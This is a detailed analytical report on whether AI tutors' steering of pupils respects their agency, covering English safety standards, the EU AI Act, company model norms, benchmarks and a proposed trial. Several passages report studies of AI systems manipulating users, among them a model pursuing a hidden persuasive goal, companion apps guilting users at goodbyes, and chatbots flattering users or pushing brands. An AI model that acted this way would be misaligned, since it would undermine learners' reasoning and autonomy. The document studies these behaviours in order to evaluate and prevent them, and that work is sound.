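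The department's list covers most of the doubtful things Lena's tutor might do. Its example of social pressure, "Your peers have already completed this task", is nearly the same as the remark about her classmates. The streak warning threatens a loss. The sales pitch after a friendly chat prolongs use and mixes teaching with promotion. "I'm sure you can do this" expresses unjustified confidence and breaks a separate rule against statements such as "I think", which the department bans because they make software seem like a person.

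Nothing on the list covers the silent switch to an easier problem. The standards don't forbid influence just because it is hidden, so they differ from the account that defines manipulation by its secrecy. Allowing a single silent switch seems right. If the tutor kept Lena on easier work for weeks, the only relevant rule would be the general one that companies should make their products' decision-making understandable to users.

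The ban on rewards exempts those that are open, low-stakes and educationally justified, such as a completion badge. These rewards must not be tied to real-world benefits, personal worth, social status, academic achievement or anything else outside the task. A badge for factoring ten equations should therefore be fine, but a leaderboard probably isn't, because it offers status. A company could give Lena a badge for practicing on 40 days if it could justify the badge educationally, but it couldn't warn her that she is about to lose it. This distinction is sensible because the warning is what makes it hard for her to stop.

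Two of the rules seem to conflict. A tutor may not threaten the "withholding of benefits if users fail to complete certain actions", but it must withhold the full solution until Lena makes an attempt. Presumably this is because the attempt teaches her, whereas losing a streak only penalizes her for stopping. The department doesn't explain the difference, and a developer who applied the list without considering the purpose of each item could forbid the hint.

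### Whether teaching can do without persuasion

A literal ban on persuasive strategies would rule out much of teaching. When a tutor shows Lena the satellite records of the sun's output to change her mind about why the planet has warmed, it is persuading her. Under every account of manipulation, this kind of influence is the legitimate alternative to manipulating her.

The department almost certainly didn't mean to ban persuasion through reasons and honest encouragement. All its examples involve misleading, pressuring or exploiting people, and Phillipson spoke of restricting "persuasive or exploitative design", which suggests features built to keep children on an app. The wording would be clearer if it dropped "persuasive" and stated that tutors may give reasons and honest encouragement.

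The broader items on the list are easier to defend. An inspector can check whether the tutor mentions classmates, but not whether news about them is useful evidence, because that depends on what Lena was thinking. A rule for software can reasonably forbid some things that aren't manipulation when those cases are rare and a tutor can teach well without them.

The rule against first-person statements has a drawback, because it forbids even very honest ones. Instead of "I'm not going to give you the answer yet", a tutor would have to write something like "This system shows the full solution after an attempt". A tutor can still play a confused pupil, because the department allows role-play that is brief, clearly framed and justified by the lesson.

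### An older pupil who objects

Colleges teach both 17-year-olds and adults, but the rules on withholding answers don't let either group opt out. Suppose a 17-year-old physics student who can already factor tells the tutor that she only wants the roots of an equation. If the tutor still insists on giving hints, it overrides her reasonable judgment about her own work.

The standards' exception for prior knowledge might apply to her, since she already knows factoring. Even if it doesn't, one genuine attempt should get her the solution. A developer can also let her change modes herself after a short delay instead of requiring teacher approval. Read this way, the rule delays her by a minute or two. But the software determines whether her attempt was genuine, and a developer worried about compliance will probably make that check strict.

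Time limits interfere with Lena more. Products must enforce a hard limit that learners can't bypass and only a teacher or administrator can reset. The limit protects her from a tutor that keeps her up at night, but it could also lock a 17-year-old out the evening before an exam, when no teacher is there to reset it. Adults at a college have a stronger complaint, since the usual reasons for overriding children don't apply to them. The department could meet most of these objections by letting older students turn off the hints-first setting for a given piece of work, unless their teacher has a reason to lock it.

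### Reactions in England

Pupils supported the update. Tim Davies, who worked on the government's consultation with them, writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) that many of the changes reflect what students said. He also suspected that many tools schools were then using or considering would not yet comply. Third Space Learning, a tutoring company, told schools in *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* that the standards give them "firmer ground" when they question a supplier. The company has an interest in encouraging those questions if it expects its own product to meet the standards.

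It is less certain whether anyone will check the answers. In evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute said that existing certification schemes rely heavily on vendors' own documents, with little independent verification. MPs heard in September that school leaders are struggling to keep up with AI, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). University of Oxford researchers are working with the department on practical examples of the standards, and AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* invites people to submit imagined scenarios. Examples would help most where the standards' wording is unclear, as it is on persuasion and genuine attempts.

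Other critics object to how the government is introducing AI tutors. Kenney reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (2026) that human tutors want the government to consult them before it rolls out its AI tutoring program, which they fear will lack human oversight. The researcher Ben Williamson, whom Downes quotes in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (2026), argues that plans for a national AI tutoring standard leave little room for the idea that AI is a "contested technology" that the public should debate. Detailed rules about flattery and badges don't address his objection, because they were written on the assumption that schools will use AI tutors.

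The government has since moved toward enforcement. On November 10, 2026, it set out a government-run certification scheme for educational technology. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that participation may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). A week later, an education minister, Paul Waugh, said that schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with a tutoring program, unless he meant only general-purpose chatbots.

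### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its ban on manipulation covers much less. Article 5 prohibits AI that uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Using such a technique isn't enough to break the law. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the remaining conditions, the system must also

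- have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior
- do so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
- cause her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made
- be reasonably likely to cause her or someone else significant harm.

Deception doesn't have to be intentional, so a company couldn't defend a tutor's manipulative parting question by saying that it emerged from testing. The harm condition would usually protect the company, though. According to EPR, a network of disability service providers, the European Commission's guidelines count physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but only if it is significant. If Lena loses ten minutes of sleep because of a streak warning, the harm almost certainly isn't significant. The harm from a tutor that drove children into compulsive late-night use might qualify. The English standards ban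 streak warnings without requiring proof of harm.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) describes a case the guidelines permit, in which an AI system uses subliminal techniques to teach a language, provided it is transparent and respects the user's autonomy. The system can be transparent even though a subliminal technique works only if people don't notice it. An app can explain beforehand that it will flash words too briefly to see, and the learner can agree to that, much as Lena can agree in September to planted errors in October.

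The Act also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. A tutor that waits until Lena has failed twice before mentioning the paid version takes advantage of her frustration. A regulator would still have to show that her vulnerability came from her age and that buying a subscription was likely to do her significant harm.

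The ban on emotion recognition applies without proof of harm. EPALE, the Commission's adult-learning platform, explains that the Act prohibits it in education except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, so a tutor may not watch Lena's face for boredom but may notice that she has typed "I hate this". England, by contrast, expects products to look for "negative emotional cues in language or behaviour" as signs of distress. A company that sells in both markets can look for these cues in what pupils write, but would need to rely on the medical or safety exception to look for them in pupils' faces.

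Education is also one of the Act's high-risk areas, though not every system used there is high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. High-risk systems include those that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the purpose is to steer a student's learning within an institution. A school tutor that marks Lena's work and picks her next problem would probably be high-risk, but a general chatbot on her own phone probably wouldn't. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The bans on manipulation and emotion recognition have applied since February 2025.

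### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies that make general chatbots have their own written norms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should consider a user's deeper goals as well as her request, respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and care about her long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

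Under its constitution, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason. It may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it could mention Friday's test to a student but not invent a deadline. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. By this standard, Ruth should get the number for her tax form, and Daniel, who asked for drilling, should get hints. Lena's case is harder because she has only typed an equation. Asking what she would want on reflection raises the problem of hypothetical consent again, but Claude could ask her whether she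 is practicing.

A company that builds a tutor on Claude can settle the matter in advance because, under the constitution, Claude should also respect such companies' reasonable product decisions. OpenAI included a nearly identical example in the 2024 first version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models. A developer has told the model to tutor with hints, and a student orders it to ignore that and solve the problem. The recommended reply continues to guide the student.

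OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) committed the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". It also told models to avoid language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on them. OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update on how models should relate to teenagers, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October 29 update that covers human intent, memory and personalization and changes some default behavior. A school that checked the rules when it chose a tutor in the summer would therefore need to check them again by the end of the year.

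Anthropic and the Department for Education also disagree about rules. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but generally prefer to cultivate judgment because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. The English standards impose a similar rule. A product that responds to a distressed pupil must always direct her to human help.

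For a school tutor, the department has the better argument on most points. A teacher can check whether a product mentions classmates or gives a solution before an attempt, but she can't inspect a model's judgment, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends. Judgment is more useful when the list doesn't cover a case or its requirements conflict, as with the 17-year-old who only wants the roots. In England, the supplier that deals with the school is responsible for meeting the standards, whichever company's model it uses.

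## How to test whether a tutor's steering respects agency

Lena's school can't conclude that a tutor respects pupils' agency just because the company says that it raises test scores, that pupils like it and that nobody has complained of manipulation. All of this could be true of a tutor that flatters pupils, picks every problem for them and keeps them up late. Test scores don't show how a tutor got pupils to work, people often enjoy flattery, and nobody complains about steering they haven't noticed.

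Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish *process harm*, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning whether or not the attempt succeeds, from *outcome harm*, which comes from changing someone's beliefs or behavior to their disadvantage. In their nine studies, with 10,101 participants, a Google model discussed public policy, finance or health while pursuing a hidden goal. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. So a school would need to check a tutor's messages and its effects on learners separately.

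No single measure shows that steering is legitimate, but several together can make it hard for a manipulative tutor to appear legitimate. A company can start by checking the tutor's messages before any pupil sees them.

### Checking what the tutor writes

The most detailed test for tutors is *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, March 2026), a benchmark that sorts the risks of AI tutoring into 11 categories with 48 narrower risks.

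| Category | Examples of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | The tutor does the thinking, or its fluency passes for understanding |
| Epistemic | The learner accepts claims on the tutor's authority |
| Metacognitive | She stops checking her own work |
| Motivational and affective | She loses curiosity, or works for marks instead of mastery |
| Developmental and equity | The help is too hard, too easy or culturally biased |
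| Instructional alignment | The tutor drifts from the goal of the lesson |
| Behavioral and inquiry | It goes along with requests to do the assignment |
| Ethical and epistemic integrity | Her work no longer shows what she understands |
| Informational | It says something false or one-sided |
| Reflective and critical | It never challenges her or compares views |
| Pedagogical relationship | She trusts it too much, depends on it or grows attached to it |

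In one example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor has her put 2 into the equation and check whether it works. An unsafe one says that x is 5 and writes out the derivation, which is correct and clear but leaves her nothing to do.

To build the test, Hazra and colleagues took about 500 problems from each of mathematics, physics and chemistry and added requests that invite bad tutoring. This produced 3,135 single messages and 2,820 conversations in which a student gradually pushes harder over five to eight turns. They gave these to ten open models and GPT-5-mini. Three other models then voted on whether each reply was harmful.

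The average harm rate changed most in the relationship category, rising from 17.7% for single messages to 77.8% for conversations. The rate for false or misleading content fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and on single messages the largest Qwen2.5 model beat the smallest in only 17 of 33 comparisons. Hazra and colleagues write that every model had harm rates above 60% in at least five categories, but their figures for single messages show GPT-5-mini above 60% in at most three categories in any subject.

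A company that tests only single replies could miss a lot. But the conversations were designed to trap the tutors, so the results don't show that ordinary tutoring gets worse as it goes on. Most of the models date from 2024, and none is current. The categories mostly concern tutors that help too much. None directly covers guilt, streaks or sales, so a tutor that withheld every answer could do well even if it nagged Lena to stay.

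*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closer to testing for manipulation. It scores general assistants on six behaviors, including encouraging learning and not manipulating the user's values. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, which a single total score would have hidden.

### Whether people agree on what is manipulative

These benchmarks use AI judges, whose judgments can be checked against people's, but people often disagree about manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports that when five college students judged whether dialogues contained manipulation, their agreement was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The students found anger and shaming fairly easy to judge, but not accusation, denial or feigned innocence.

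Raters still disagree about manipulation when they are trained or use finer scales. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 AI conversations from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to about a third of them. Their agreement was 0.61 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), raters chose the more manipulative of two AI answers. Pairs of raters made the same choice 59% of the time, compared with about 60% expected by chance. *MentalManip* (2024) attributes some of the disagreement to raters' different thresholds for calling something manipulation.

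Raters agree much more when they look for named tactics. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), two raters checked companion apps' replies to users' goodbyes for tactics such as guilt, pressure to answer, and hints about what the user would miss by leaving. Their agreement ranged from 0.91 to 1. A school should therefore ask raters "Does this message mention a streak?" rather than "Is this message manipulative?" People will still disagree about whether streak warnings belong on the list of tactics, but they can argue about that rule openly.

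It also matters who rates the tutor's messages. In *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts rate 1,021 short texts about influence on young people. In one text, a mother tells her son that nobody will take him seriously in ripped jeans. A teenage rater thought the consequences for him would be significant, while a communication expert thought they would be moderate. This is only one pair of ratings, but a school that wants to know how a tutor's message strikes a 15-year-old should have some 15-year-olds rate it. Each rater also judged 30 texts a second time, near the end of the rating work. A school could do the same to check whether each rater's judgments are consistent.

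### The disclosure test

The disclosure test is to tell learners about an influence and see whether it still works and whether they still accept it. The simplest way to run it is to tell a random half of the learners. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, suggests that people need to know at least that something is meant to influence them, and toward what. To disclose the silent switch to an easier problem, Lena's tutor might say, "I've picked an easier problem so you can practice the step you're stuck on."

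Most later experiments have contradicted the philosopher Luc Bovens's 2009 suggestion that nudges "work best in the dark". *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants and found that disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage may not be real, because it disappeared in the studies that also had a group with no nudge. Two corrections for missing studies also put it at about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. The pooled results give no clear sign that telling people about a nudge weakens it, but in some experiments it does. In one that Michaelsen describes, disclosure cut the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

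This evidence applies less to tutoring than it seems to. About 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues pooled came from defaults, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or website. Michaelsen adds that many participants didn't take in the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. Others noticed the undisclosed nudge on their own, as 71% of students did in one experiment. The groups with and without disclosure may therefore have known much the same things about the nudge.

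People may also have gone along to please the researcher, who often benefited from the nudge and approved their pay. Lena is in a similar position if the tutor comes from her school. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which preselecting a set of elective courses worked better when students learned that the university had set the default. A disclosure can thus act as a recommendation from someone in authority.

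Thinking about a nudge can affect people differently from just hearing about it. *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support* reports a survey of 24,303 people in the G7 countries about automatic appointments for COVID-19 boosters. People who had to reflect on automatic enrollment approved of it less and said they were less likely to get the booster. The policy was hypothetical, but the result is a reason to give learners time to think about a tutor's steering and a question to answer about it, as well as a notice.

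The timing of disclosure matters as well. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or pushed a brand. With no warnings, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%, while a briefing beforehand made no clear difference. Yet 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings didn't make them flag more. If this carries over to tutoring, a general notice at the start of the school year is a weak disclosure, and asking pupils whether they noticed any manipulation is a poor way to test for it.

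An influence can be wrong even if it still works after disclosure, like Mike's open guilt trip, so acceptance has to be part of the test. An influence can also stop working once disclosed for innocent reasons. If the tutor says which line contains the planted error, Lena has nothing left to find. For moves like this, the company should disclose the practice in advance, remind her of it now and then, and ask afterward whether she minds. It should expect some objections, since Michaelsen cites two studies in which people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they found out later.

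The purpose of the test is clearer in light of Tarsney's standard in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), which counts an AI's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Telling Lena why the app shows her a streak warning brings her a little closer to those conditions, if she understands the explanation and is alert.

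### Unassisted performance after a delay

An evaluator can find out whether steering taught Lena anything by testing her without the tutor on new problems some weeks later. The comparison group should be similar pupils who had a different tutor or none. The results must also include pupils who gave up on the tutor, because leaving them out would make an exasperating tutor look effective. Practice scores can't replace this test, as the Turkish trial showed.

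Inon pointed out that the average can rise even when some pupils do worse. If four-fifths of pupils gain 0.25 standard deviations and the rest lose 0.25, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. Researchers can't directly observe each pupil's gain or loss, but they can compare effects for groups they name in advance, such as pupils who started with low marks. They should also report hours of practice, because a tutor that doubles Lena's homework to raise her score slightly takes up evenings she might have wanted for something else.

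Even a large and lasting gain doesn't show that a tutor's methods were legitimate, as Mr. Hall's invented deadline showed. The test is better at identifying tutors whose steering is unjustified. If a tutor makes Lena work for her own good, but after a month she has learned nothing extra, it can no longer justify its steering by the benefit to her.

### Growth in planning and help-seeking

A tutor could teach Lena algebra and leave her unable to study without it. Companies often offer engagement as evidence of agency, but a pupil can click, answer and persist all evening without deciding anything. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, therefore look at who has authority over each decision. They call their method the Agency Allocation Framework and illustrate it with what a learner does when she gets stuck. Applied to Lena, its five steps go like this:

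1. **Specify the decision.** Lena can ask for a hint, try again, ask a question, wait or quit. She can also ask her father or take a walk, but the tutor's logs won't show it.
2. **Identify who takes part in it.** Lena can request help. The tutor controls when hints appear and how many attempts she gets, and her school may limit both.
3. **Describe how the options are arranged.** A hint that pops up after two errors leaves less to her than one she has to ask for. Researchers should also record whether she can refuse help or put it off.
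4. **State the evidence and who is accountable.** Logs contain hints, errors and pauses, but not whether she felt able to refuse. If she asks for many hints, she may be gaming the system, using it well or becoming dependent. Researchers should say how they will tell these apart, and who answers for the outcome in each case.
5. **Set the period to judge.** Hints may help her finish tonight's work but leave her worse at judging, by the summer, when she needs one.

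Borchers and colleagues compare this to registering a study in advance, because researchers commit themselves before they see results that suit them. But the framework doesn't produce a score, so two teams could fill in all five steps identically and still disagree about whether Lena has enough control. The framework is also new, and its tutoring example is an illustration, not a study. The ten earlier papers that Borchers and colleagues reviewed, all from one conference series, don't supply a ready measure either, because none of them measured agency separately from engagement, choice or help-seeking.

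A more direct test of help-seeking is whether Lena asks for help when she needs it. An evaluator could give her 12 problems with hints on request, six like those she recently solved alone and six like those she recently got wrong. She is judging her needs well if she asks for help with five of the hard ones and one of the easy ones, but not if she asks for help with three of each. To test planning, the evaluator could give her a free hour before an exam and see whether she works on her weak topics. Pupils who didn't use the tutor should do both exercises too, since 15-year-olds become better planners even without it.

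Fewer requests for help are weak evidence of growth by themselves. Lena may be asking less because she has learned to factor, or because she is guessing or asking another chatbot. She can also plan well without planning to do mathematics. If she decides, after thinking about it, to spend the hour on music, scoring her planning only on algebra would penalize her for using her agency.

### Overrides and endorsement

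Learners can also judge the steering themselves, by switching it off or by saying what they think of it. Neither counts for much unless they know what the tutor does, what they lose by it, and where to switch the steering off.

People can go along with steering without consenting to it. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 people in Britain whether they agreed to a nudge, then set all of them to donate to charity by default. The default worked as well on those who had refused as on those who had agreed, and nudging people against their consent lowered welfare. So if Lena keeps her tutor on "hints first", she may have chosen that setting or just never changed it.

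Pressing the override is also hard to interpret. Some of the programming students who pressed "See Solution" may only have wanted to check their work. Asking "What did you want the solution for?" after the click would identify some of these cases. Other pupils may avoid the button because their teacher sees a record of its use. A researcher could test this by hiding the record for some classes.

In *An experimental investigation into whether choice architecture interventions are considered ethical*, people read descriptions of nudges and rated how acceptable each was, how much it limited their freedom and how well they expected it to work. To test whether pupils endorse the steering they have experienced, researchers could ask them the same questions after presenting the best case against it. The researchers should also find and survey pupils who quit. Even then, a favorable answer is stronger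 evidence after eight weeks than after eight years, because years of steering may have helped to produce the approval.

### Audits

A school can't run all these tests on every product, so several groups propose audits instead. Pietarinen and Shi (2026), in *Manipulation and Deception in Generative AI-Mediated Education*, have the most ambitious plan for education. It follows three principles: influence should be morally legitimate, tools should support a learner's judgment rather than replace it, and education should protect her ability to think for herself. They want to distinguish nudging, persuasion, manipulation and deception, and to test the thresholds between them on hard cases, considering autonomy, virtue and outcomes. From this they would develop a "legitimacy audit" and design rules, such as giving reasons, letting learners contest decisions and not sounding more confident than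 the evidence allows.

The audit is one of this research program's expected results, so schools can't use it yet. The plan to judge hard cases from several standpoints is sensible, because an audit built on one theory of manipulation would repeat that theory's mistakes. But the standpoints will sometimes lead to different judgments about Lena's streak, and the auditors will then need a way to decide.

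Existing checklists are more modest. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) has organizations write down what separates legitimate influence from manipulation in their own setting, monitor interactions against those criteria and review complaints. Written criteria are useful because outsiders can object to them, but complaints will catch little if most people don't notice manipulation. Ganapini (2023), in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, argues against judging a technique in isolation, because several small risks can add up to a serious one. For example, a badge may be harmless in a classroom but riskier on a phone at midnight with no adult around.

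### A trial with three arms

Nobody seems to have tested whether a tutor that withholds answers has to keep its reasons to itself, or whether pupils who can overrule it learn less. A trial with three versions of one tutor could answer both questions:

- **Unexplained.** The tutor gives hints first and doesn't say why unless the pupil asks.
- **Explained.** It gives the same hints, but says that working through a step usually helps people remember it and that this may take longer tonight.
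- **Explained with an override.** It says the same, and adds that the pupil can have the full solution whenever she wants it.

In all three versions, the tutor never pretends not to know the answer, and it shows the solution after six failed attempts so that nobody stays stuck. Pupils use it for eight weeks of algebra. Four weeks after they stop, they take a test on new problems and do the planning and help-seeking exercises. They also all answer the same question about what the tutor was doing, so that the researchers know whether they understood the explanation. Then the pupils hear about all three versions and rate the one they had.

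The trial has to be large, because the differences are probably small. Suppose the smallest difference worth finding is 0.15 standard deviations, about what the adaptive problem sequence achieved in Taipei. To have an 80% chance of detecting it between two arms at the usual 5% level, each arm needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² = 15.68 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 697 pupils.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. That makes about 700 pupils in each arm and 2,100 in total.

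This assumes that the researchers assign pupils one by one, but pupils talk. If Lena's neighbor has an override and she doesn't, she will hear about it by lunchtime. Assigning whole classes avoids this, at a price. Classmates share a teacher and resemble each other, so each additional pupil from the same class provides less new information. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the researchers must multiply the sample by

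1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4.

Each arm then needs 697 × 3.4 ≈ 2,370 pupils, or 95 classes. A three-arm trial needs 285 classes and more than 7,000 pupils, which makes it slightly larger than the Tennessee fractions experiment.

Three arms allow three comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a false positive. Strictly correcting for this raises the required sample from 697 to about 930 pupils per arm, or 3,160 per arm if the trial assigns whole classes. Testing pupils beforehand reduces the number needed. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, the first test accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in the second, and a trial that assigns pupils individually needs only about 355 per arm without the correction.

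A trial that finds no difference between the explained and unexplained groups could still miss a small loss from explaining. With 697 individually assigned pupils in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.105 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the two groups scored the same, the researchers could rule out a loss of 0.15 standard deviations, but not a loss of 0.05.

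To test whether withholding answers works at all, the trial would need a fourth arm whose tutor explains solutions in full from the start. Pisan has proposed this comparison.

### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Explained pupils learn as much as unexplained ones and accept the hints | The tutor had no need to keep quiet about its reasons and should give them |
| Explained pupils learn less | The steering partly depended on not being understood, or the message was tiresome; try another wording before deciding |
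| Pupils with an override learn as much as those without | Nothing in the learning results supports a lock |
| Pupils with an override learn less but prefer having it | Learning and control conflict, and the learner's age and goals matter |
| Pupils like the tutor, but no version beats ordinary practice on the later test | Their approval isn't evidence of learning; look for flattery |
| Scores rise, but planning or help-seeking gets worse | The tutor is making decisions that it should be handing back |

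To interpret the fifth row, the researchers would need some classes with no tutor. They should also compare whole arms, not pupils who pressed the override with pupils who didn't. Those who press it may be weaker, busier or already finished, so a gap between the two groups wouldn't show the override's effect.

The hardest result to judge would be that pupils learn more but resent the steering. Suppose pupils who have the steering explained but can't override it score 0.15 standard deviations higher than those who have it explained and can. But 40% of the pupils without an override say they wouldn't accept such a tutor again, against 15% of those with one. The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. On a 20-question test with a standard deviation of four questions, it equals 0.6 of a question.

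The next step is to find out what the pupils resent. If they resent hints on problems they had already mastered, the company can fix the tutor and keep most of the gain. A chirpy tone is even easier to fix. If they feel fooled, the explanation failed, and the school can't rely on it as disclosure. But some may understand the tutor and still object to having no say. Better wording won't give them a say, and the school is testing whether they have one.

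If that objection remains, adults like Daniel should get the override. A school has more latitude to withhold it from Lena, but it should still follow pupils for longer than four weeks. If pupils without an override drop mathematics more often the following year than those with one, the lock has led them to learn less algebra overall.

### What the data cannot settle

Two schools could agree on all the results and still make different choices. One might keep the lock because its pupils will need algebra, while the other might decide that a gain of 0.6 of a question doesn't justify overruling 40% of them. Testing more pupils would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't show how much resentment a given gain is worth.

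People also make value judgments before collecting any data. Someone chose 0.15 as the smallest difference worth finding, and chose to test algebra rather than, for example, how pupils feel about mathematics. Someone also has to decide whether a gain for most pupils can make up for a loss to a few. Renzo holds that a tutor that imposes its ends on Lena wrongs her even if every result is good, so no trial could refute his view.

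A school can at least make these judgments openly, before the results come in. For example, it could agree with pupils and parents to keep the lock only if the gain is at least 0.15 standard deviations and no more than one pupil in five would refuse the tutor again. Other thresholds could also be reasonable, but publishing them in advance prevents the school and the company from choosing them afterward to fit the product.
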